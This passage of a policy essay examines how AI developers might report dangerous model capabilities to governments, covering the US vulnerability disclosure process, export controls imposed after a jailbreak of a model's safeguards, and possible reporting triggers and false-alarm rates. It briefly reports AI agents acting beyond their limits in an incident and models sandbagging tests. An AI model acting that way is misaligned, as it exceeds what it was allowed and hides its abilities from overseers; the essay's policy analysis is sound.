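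The usual reply is that small failures tend to come before large ones, so collecting reports of near-misses can give people warning before the worst happens. The summer of 2026 offers some support. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, and Mission Local cites a September Reuters report that tied the company to a previously undisclosed incident that same month, in which agents hijacked a German website. If OpenAI had understood these events at the time and reported them promptly, officials could have known, about two months before the Hugging Face attack, that its agents were acting outside their limits. Before the next big test, they could have asked what had changed. They might not have asked, and the public evidence doesn't show how much OpenAI understood in May.

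Reporting near-misses narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because whether an event could foreseeably have led to an incident depends partly on what the model can do. An unsecured connection between a sandbox and the internet is a minor fault if the model inside is weak, but an emergency if it is the model that can attack hospitals. A company therefore has to assess its model's abilities to know which near-misses to report, though it at least has an event with a known date to start from.

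A developer with good security might also have no near-misses, as in the original replica hospital test. If companies had to report only failures, the government would learn least about the most careful ones, including those whose tests are most likely to be reliable.

The reply is weaker still for biological weapons. Hacking causes many incidents, most of which do limited damage, so officials can learn from the early ones. But if a model helps someone design a pathogen, there may be no visible incident until that person releases it. A developer might catch a suspicious user and report the attempt as a near-miss, but only if the user was using the model through the developer's own service. If the user had downloaded an open-weight model, the first incident reported could be an outbreak.

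## The case against trusting governments with the information

Warning a government about a dangerous capability helps only if officials use the warning to protect people. Critics doubt that they will. They worry that an agency that learns a new way to break into computers will exploit it and keep it secret from the likely victims so that it keeps working. They also worry about retaliation, because admitting that a model is dangerous gives officials a reason to act against its developer.

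Officials could exploit the information without being corrupt. Suppose the model that broke into the replica hospital could also break into a foreign defence ministry that runs the same outdated program. If officials warn the company that makes the program, it will issue a fix, and the ministry will install it too. An intelligence officer who argues for waiting six months is doing her job, and what she learns in that time might save lives. But real hospitals that run the program would bear the risk of the delay without being consulted.

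### How the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw

Governments have faced this choice for years with software. The United States makes it through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which "equities" are the competing interests of different agencies. It covers zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. The charter, the U.S. Government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), lays out these steps:

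1. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either telling the vendor or keeping the flaw secret.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, their experts have seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. A review board decides, by vote if it can't reach consensus. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
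5. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency tells the vendor, within seven business days when possible. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year until someone discloses or fixes the flaw.

The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding need for secrecy. Board members consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, whether users would install a patch, and how useful the flaw is for spying. The CIA and NSA have seats, but so do the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments. Nobody represents software companies or the public. The Department of Health and Human Services has no permanent seat, though it could join a case that affected hospitals.

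Outsiders can't tell how often the board chooses secrecy. Officials used to claim that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed, but they gave no counts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* later gave a count of 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal year 2023, including 29 new cases and 10 that the board had kept secret in earlier years. The board would have kept about three new flaws secret that year if the 29 were 90% of new cases, or 29 if they were half.

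Some flaws never reach the board because agencies can leave out those they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under similar terms, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA was reviewing its flaws, and not in the way the charter required. The process is also a policy rather than a law, so a president can change it. Jason Healey of Columbia University could easily imagine secrecy becoming the default unless there is a reason to disclose.

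### EternalBlue

EternalBlue shows what can happen when an agency keeps a software flaw secret. It was an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw, and that former officials called the intelligence it produced extraordinary. The NSA apparently warned Microsoft because it had learned that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April.

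In May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, which locked up hundreds of thousands of computers around the world. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. NotPetya, which they blamed on the Russian military, followed in June. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) uses the two attacks to illustrate the conflicting interests involved when the US government exploits vulnerabilities.

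When WannaCry struck, hospitals had had two months to install the patch, and many had not. An earlier warning would not have protected every hospital, but five more years would have protected many, if only because hospitals replace some of their computers in that time.

The NSA had bet that nobody else would find or steal the flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of zero-days in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). The flaws lasted about seven years on average, and outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of them in a year. If that rate held steady, about a third would be exposed after seven years (1 − 0.943⁷). That is a large risk for a flaw in Windows, though it may be acceptable for one in an obscure program.

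### Reporting rules in China and Europe

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report vulnerabilities to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a civilian regulator, within 48 hours of learning about them. In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 paper for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry's platform shares these reports with the national computer emergency team, whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service.

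Cary and Del Rosso showed that spies can get the reports, but not that they used any particular one. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that a rise in zero-day attacks from China probably reflected the rule, but the timing is weak evidence that the rule caused the rise.

Alibaba's case involves both exploitation and retaliation. In November 2021 an engineer at its cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging program that companies use worldwide, and followed ordinary disclosure practice by telling the volunteers who maintain it. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it too.

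European critics raised a similar objection to a democratic government's plan. The European Commission's draft Cyber Resilience Act would have made manufacturers report any flaw that attackers were exploiting within 24 hours, usually before a patch existed. In October 2023 dozens of security experts, including Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, signed an open letter opposing the rule. They warned that dozens of agencies would share a live list of unpatched flaws, that these agencies could do little to fix the flaws, and that spies or thieves might use the list. They wanted the law to ban agencies from using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, and to delay reporting until a fix was public.

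Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline, which took effect on 11 September 2026, but made a leak less damaging. The first notice can be very short, and the fuller one due within 72 hours only has to describe the flaw in general terms. The national team that receives a report can also delay sharing it with other countries if that would be unsafe. These changes do little about misuse by that team.

### What is different about an AI capability

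Once the NSA knew about the Windows fault, it could use it in attacks without any help from Microsoft. An agency that learns that a model can break into hospital computers still needs access to the model to use that ability. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can monitor what the agency does, refuse some requests and close its account. A short report that describes the finding but leaves out the method is of little use to a spy.

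This protection is weaker when the government gets the model as well as the report. Some of the models that CAISI tests may have their safeguards switched off, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*. Intelligence agencies can also become customers. The newsletter Resilient Cyber relayed reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. The agency may have been looking for security holes in American networks, which is the protective use that supporters of reporting want, but if it was looking for them in foreign networks, it had a reason to keep quiet about what it found. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any agency can run the model unobserved.

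A model can also find ordinary software flaws in enormous numbers. In April 2026 an early version of Mythos found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A developer that gave the government such a list would be handing over the kind of material the VEP was designed to handle, but far more of it. The VEP's board normally meets once a month, and in fiscal 2023 the process led to 39 disclosures. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret, because AI will find so many.

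Developers can limit the temptation by telling the software's vendors at the same time as the government. Under the charter, a flaw counts as publicly known once its vendor is aware of it, so the board no longer decides whether to disclose it. An agency could still use the flaw until the vendor fixed it, but not for five years. Telling only the government, under a blanket confidentiality agreement, might have the opposite effect. The charter lets agreements with private partners restrict what agencies disclose, so a clause protecting a developer's secrets could help keep a flaw secret from its vendor.

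The ability to hack is harder to monopolise than a software flaw. If hacking models spread as fast as the pathogen-design tool in IAPS's scenario, a government that withheld its warning would gain a year's advantage at most, and hospitals would lose most or all of their time to prepare. An agency also has less to lose by warning about a model than about a flaw. A patch can make a stolen or purchased hacking tool worthless overnight, but a model can be used to look for another way into the network. The agency could therefore tell hospitals to strengthen their networks and still find the model useful abroad.

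Exploitation is a smaller worry with biological capabilities, since nearly every country has joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, and a government has few lawful uses for a better pathogen. A government could still be slow to warn anyone for other reasons, such as fear of revealing the pathogen's design.

### The June 2026 export controls

Retaliation is a worry for every kind of dangerous ability, and the best-known example among developers is the action against Anthropic's Fable. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic had spent weeks letting the US government, UK AISI and private testers attack Fable's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access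 to Fable 5* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, then found a prompt that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite those safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, apparently called the administration on 11 June, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. At 5:21 the next afternoon, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department that a company needs a licence for particular exports.

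The letter covered access to either model by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, or giving someone access to one, as something it could control in this way. Commerce's legal argument relied partly on the risk that the models would reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

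Anthropic and the government disagree about what led to the export controls. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to officials' concerns. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the White House task force, later claimed that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic's statement that evening did not mention a request to pull back a model.

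They also disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But it reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code, and that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers essentially no advantage over tools already available. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake in the result.

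On 26 June Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW described, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after the company agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. The settlement covered only those two models, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out, so officials could impose the same controls on the next one.

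Amazon found the problem, and it was a flaw in Fable's safeguards rather than a newly discovered ability, so this was not a clear case of punishing a company for reporting. Still, any developer deciding whether to file a capability report will notice that Anthropic cooperated before the launch and got neither a detailed explanation nor a hearing. It may also notice that staying silent wouldn't have helped, because someone else can report the problem to the White House. A developer that expects its finding to get out has some reason to report it first, with its own account of the evidence.

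A report might also expose a company to enforcement of export rules. According to Homeland Security News Wire, a test for dangerous cyber or weapons abilities could itself release controlled information to whoever runs it, including a foreign employee. If a capability report named everyone involved in the test, as IAPS proposes, it could give the Commerce Department, which enforces those rules, the names of employees who should have had a licence.

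### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The other case that worries developers is Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for anything lawful. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from military systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

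Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts split over them. In August a federal judge in California threw out one designation, finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the retaliation was for speaking publicly about how the government should use AI.

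On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The law behind it covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, however good Anthropic's intentions. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let officials punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably grant the request.

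The case didn't involve a capability report, but the appeals court's reasoning could affect one. A developer that reports a dangerous ability will normally describe how it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A hospital would find that reassuring, but a Pentagon lawyer could treat it as evidence that the developer controls what the military can do with the product. The ruling concerns only what the Pentagon buys and what its contractors use, so it wouldn't let officials take a model off the market, but losing the Pentagon's business is a serious penalty for some companies.

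In October Michael turned the Fable case into a general warning. The day after the task force's first formal meeting, interviewers asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He said they were, and that the government had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael is also designing the incident-reporting process, so he is threatening the companies whose candour he wants. He has also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

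Threats may produce more reports, at least from large companies. Anthropic promised to share more with the government after the controls than before them. But a company under pressure will mostly share what it expects officials to find out anyway, and the most valuable reports concern things only the developer knows. Companies on bad terms with the administration have the most to fear. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register that if officials have a say in who gets early access to models, they could use that power against such companies.

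### Possible limits on governments

The simplest protection against exploitation is to send reports to a body that doesn't break into computers, such as CISA. The drawback is that the NSA has much of the government's hacking expertise, and the June executive order relies on it to judge which models are dangerous. A civilian office could ask NSA specialists to check a finding on the office's machines, without letting them take the method back to the NSA. But China's industry ministry isn't a spy agency either, and the risk there depends on who receives copies of the reports.

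Written limits on use would have to bind everyone who receives the information. They could follow the 2023 letter about the Cyber Resilience Act, allowing agencies to use a report to protect people but not for intelligence, surveillance or attack. These limits would be hard to enforce, since a developer is unlikely to learn that an agency used its report to get into a foreign network. The developer would be more likely to notice if officials had to test the model on the developer's servers, where it keeps records.

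An equities process for AI capabilities could accept that some agencies will want to use what they learn, and require them to justify it to other agencies. Parts of the VEP would carry over well. Its board can already circulate advice on protection without revealing the flaw, so an AI version could tell hospitals which programs to replace without telling them which model could break in. The timetable would need to be much faster. If the board reconsidered a decision only once a year, a hospital's entire lead time could pass before the next review. Officials responsible for hospitals and other likely targets should have permanent seats, and any decision to withhold a warning should expire after a few weeks unless the board renews it.

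Reports to legislators would help show whether the board was following its own rules. The law published by govinfo requires the Director of National Intelligence to tell the congressional intelligence committees each year how many flaws agencies submitted to the VEP and how many they disclosed. The figure of 39 might never have come out without a related requirement for a public appendix. Senator Ron Wyden published the figure, but an aide to him told Zero Day that the public still doesn't know how often agencies that attack networks outvote those that defend them. For AI, Congress could ask how many reports the government received, how long agencies took to warn anyone, and whether any agency used a reported capability. An annual count would come too late to protect a particular hospital, but it could show that agencies routinely delay warnings.

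Retaliation needs a different remedy, because no sensible government would promise never to act on a report. If a model is about to help criminals attack hospitals, officials should be able to stop its release. Anthropic agrees, but wants a law requiring officials to use this power openly, fairly and on technical evidence. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government needs options between inaction and a shutdown. With Fable, for example, officials could have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique before cutting off every foreign user. They could also have put their evidence in writing, which would have made the company's reply easier to judge.

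An agreed measure of severity would help distinguish a reasonable response from a punishment. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, the Fable jailbreak would score very low on the first. But Anthropic proposed these criteria just after its own model had failed the government's test, and the companies helping to draft them also sell AI models, so officials have good reason to want their own scale.

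## What should trigger a report

An agreed scale of severity would also help settle the earlier question of when a developer should report at all. Every reporting scheme needs a trigger, a condition that obliges or invites someone to file. Officials will spend their time on harmless models if the trigger is met too easily, but hospitals may get no warning before an attack if it is hardly ever met.

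Lawmakers and companies have proposed four kinds of trigger: the computing power used to train a model, its score on a test, a forecast of the harm it could do, and a risk level that the developer defines.

### Computing power

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer can work it out before training starts. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) in the training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in both the Commerce Department's proposed rule and the FRONTIER Act. This trigger also doesn't require agreement on what counts as dangerous, and a developer can't avoid reporting by not testing the model.

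But computing power is only a rough guide to ability. Most large models that exceed the threshold will have no new dangerous ability, and a small model trained on virus data could have one while staying far below the threshold. Biden's order tried to catch such small models with a lower threshold for biological models, but lower thresholds for every speciality would soon cover much of the industry.

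Any fixed computing threshold also goes out of date. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A developer could then reach it without having to tell anyone. Advances in reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, can also unlock new abilities with less training than before, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

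Computing power is therefore a better way to decide who has to test than to decide what they have to report.

### A test score

The classified benchmark in the June 2026 order is a trigger based on a test score, though it triggers a period of government access rather than a report.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI suggested a more general score. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and go past each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. It would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

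perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would make a poor trigger for capability reports, even though OpenAI calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between developers and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch story relayed by InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. A hospital would also learn little from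 a perplexity figure about the danger it faces.

A test of one dangerous skill is more informative, but it can still miss the skill. The testers may not give the model the right tools, or the model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may later find a better way to draw the ability out. A model that fails to break into the replica hospital might later succeed with better hacking tools and no further training.

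Tests can also exaggerate. A model may answer hard written questions about viruses without being much use to a beginner holding a pipette.

### A forecast of harm

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill base their most serious category on expected damage, with a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Anthropic's draft also uses these figures as the threshold for blocking a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). OpenAI uses a much higher threshold, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore meet the bills' threshold but not OpenAI's.

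A forecast directly estimates the harm people are worried about, but it usually comes from multiplying several guesses. Suppose an analyst expects that one attack with the hospital-breaking model would reach 20 hospitals, delay urgent care for 50 patients at each, and kill 1% of them. That makes 10 deaths, well below the limit of 50. If each of the three guesses could be three times too low or too high, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 270. A developer that didn't want to report could choose low figures at every step without knowingly saying anything false.

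The bills also don't specify how likely the harm has to be. One lawyer might read the FRONTIER Act's "foreseeable and material risk" as one chance in a hundred and another as one in a hundred thousand.

Forecasts have the advantage that a developer can make them before there is a model to test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, puts risk assessment first among five principles for legislation. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants this assessment to be mandatory before companies train or deploy powerful models. Early forecasts will often be wrong, but officials who have them on file can compare them with later test results and see whose forecasts to trust.

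### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Large developers already have triggers of their own, which combine tests, forecasts and judgement. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It tracks a risk only if the route to severe harm is plausible, measurable, new compared with the tools people had before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Each area has two levels:

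| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| In general | Significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | Creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, with no ready precedent |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in making known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

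The model in the replica hospital is hard to classify even with these definitions. It carried out a whole attack on its own, which seems to fit High. But it got in through an outdated program, and OpenAI's staff might decide that a network with such a program was not "reasonably hardened". They would then need to test the model on a better-defended network.

OpenAI turns test results into a decision in four steps:

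1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. They put the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders.
3. The group decides that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs a closer look, which can include outside experts or laboratory studies.
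4. The group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and the 2025 policy commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. The responses listed for the two levels do not include notifying a government. A law or an agreement would have to add that requirement before the levels could serve as reporting triggers.

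The group considers the scores but is not bound by them. This is sensible when a test is faulty, but it means outsiders can't predict the group's decision from the scores. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the 2025 version for giving no details of the tests. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the policy covers only specific, measurable dangers that somebody has already thought of.

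### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, records that Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model to have likely crossed this threshold, partly because the model gave specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time.

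The CB-2 threshold, which concerns new weapons, used to describe a model that could assist expert-backed teams with moderate resources. In version 3.3 of its policy, Anthropic changed this to a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and it may be one, but a model that greatly helped a competent team without replacing the world's best specialists would fit the old wording better than the new.

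The main weakness of a trigger that the developer writes is that the developer can also rewrite it. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its policy in 2025, so a model that was alarmingly good at manipulating voters would no longer trigger anything under it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the policy again in August 2026. There are honest reasons for such changes, since nobody in 2023 could have written good thresholds for the models of 2026. But if the policy determined what OpenAI had to report, the company would be choosing its own reporting requirements shortly before they applied.

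The changes can also matter outside the company. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document that applies parts of its policy to its legal duties in California and the EU. A regulator that relied on such a document would need to know about every change to its wording, and preferably approve each one.

### When a developer cannot rule a danger out

A threshold also needs a standard of proof. Developers could report only when the evidence shows that a model has a dangerous ability, or they could report unless the evidence shows that it doesn't. The second standard puts the burden of proof on whoever believes the model is safe.

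Developers have sometimes strengthened their own safeguards because they could not rule out a danger, without waiting for proof. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests that could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons. Anthropic therefore released the model under ASL-3, a stronger set of protections, without having shown that it needed them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding 25 days later, so a rule that required proof would have delayed a report by 25 days.

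A little arithmetic shows when the stricter standard makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that an ability really is dangerous, *M* the cost of failing to report a dangerous one, and *F* the cost of reporting a harmless one. Reporting is worthwhile when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should report any ability it thinks has more than a 5% chance of being dangerous, even if it thinks the ability is probably harmless. Someone who insists on 95% certainty is assuming that a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed danger. That would be a strange assumption for a model that could shut down hospitals, unless a report had severe consequences for the developer.

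The stricter standard also gives developers a reason to test well, since a weak test can't rule anything out. But it becomes less informative as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but noted that the capability was hard to rule out with confidence. If every leading developer says the same about every new model, officials will learn nothing new from each report.

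### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The experiment shows how much the choice of trigger matters. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a well-equipped laboratory but no instructions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

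The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the uplift was −1.4 percentage points.

But nine successes are far too few to settle the matter. Within the trial's margin of error, models could have cut the success rate by three quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

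In the same paper, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% chance that the true figure was above 1. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but other results point the same way. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. However, the models often got DNA sequences wrong, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

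So "no significant effect" and "probably a modest effect" are both fair descriptions of the same trial, and a developer could cite whichever suited it. The triggers would respond as follows:

| Trigger | Would the result set it off? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | It makes no difference | A large enough model counts whatever the trial finds |
| A significant rise in the number of beginners who finish | No | Slightly fewer finished with models |
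| A high score on written biology tests | Probably | Leading models were already outperforming experts on several |
| Evidence of significant help to beginners, as in CB-1 | Probably not | The help was uncertain and mostly with the earlier steps |
| Failure to rule such help out | Yes | The interval reaches 2.62 |
| A forecast of 50 deaths | Nobody could say | The trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and using the product |

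Anthropic could not rule the danger out for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model under the stronger protections without waiting for the trial. Opus 4 was among the models the participants used, and the trial suggests, but doesn't prove, that those protections may have been more than it needed.

The result is also reassuring only about the models of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, because newer models make fewer of these mistakes and people are getting better at using them. A trial like this takes months, and developers have released better models by the time the results are out.

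### False alarms

Even a good test produces many false alarms when real dangers are rare. Suppose eight developers each test for five kinds of danger every quarter, which makes 160 tests a year. In 8 of them, the model has a dangerous ability. The tests catch 80% of these and wrongly flag 10% of the rest, and the developers report every flag.

| | Dangerous ability present (8) | No dangerous ability (152) | Share of reports that are right |
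|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 6.4 reported, 1.6 missed | 15.2 reported | 30% |
| Report only if an independent second test agrees | 5.1 reported, 2.9 missed | 1.5 reported | 77% |
| Report if either test raises a flag | 7.7 reported, 0.3 missed | 28.9 reported | 21% |

If developers rely on one test, officials receive about 6 correct reports and 15 mistaken ones. The test is usually right, but harmless models are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a low error rate produces more mistaken reports than correct ones. If developers report only when an independent second test agrees, about three quarters of the reports are correct, but the number of dangerous models missed rises from about 2 to 3. If they report when either test flags a model, they miss almost no dangerous models, but four in five reports are mistaken.

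The second test helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If a company's staff repeat the test with the same tools, they'll probably make the same mistakes. If the second test confirms half of the false alarms instead of a tenth, only 40% of the reports are right. The two tests may also miss the same cases, because a model that hides its ability from one may well hide it from the other. This is a good reason to have a government or outside laboratory run the second test with its own methods.

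The balance also changes as models improve. If 40 of the 160 tests concerned a dangerous ability instead of 8, 73% of the reports triggered by a single test would be correct. A trigger that seems too sensitive one year could therefore be reasonable the next.

### The CyberTipline

A clearinghouse with the 15 staff that Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed could easily handle about 22 reports a year. But developers may send far more than that, because they face a penalty for failing to report and none for sending useless reports. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a cautious lawyer would advise reporting every flag and probably some results that weren't flags.

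This has already happened in the United States with reports of child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online platforms to report apparent cases to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It received about 36 million reports in 2023. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), a Stanford Internet Observatory study led by Shelby Grossman, drew on interviews with people who send, sort and investigate the reports. It found that the volume overwhelmed police, who often couldn't tell which reports would lead them to a child in danger. Many reports lacked basic information about the suspect or the file. Others concerned memes that people had shared as jokes or in outrage, which the platforms had failed to label as memes.

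The comparison is only partly fair. The CyberTipline deals with billions of users' files, while only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so an AI clearinghouse would probably never receive millions of reports. Volume also wasn't the CyberTipline's only problem, because police lacked staff too. But the quality problem could occur with even a few hundred reports. If a clearinghouse received 300 reports that all read "we cannot rule out dangerous cyber capabilities", it would have no way to decide which to check first. Developers would need to explain how strong their evidence was.

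### What would settle the choice

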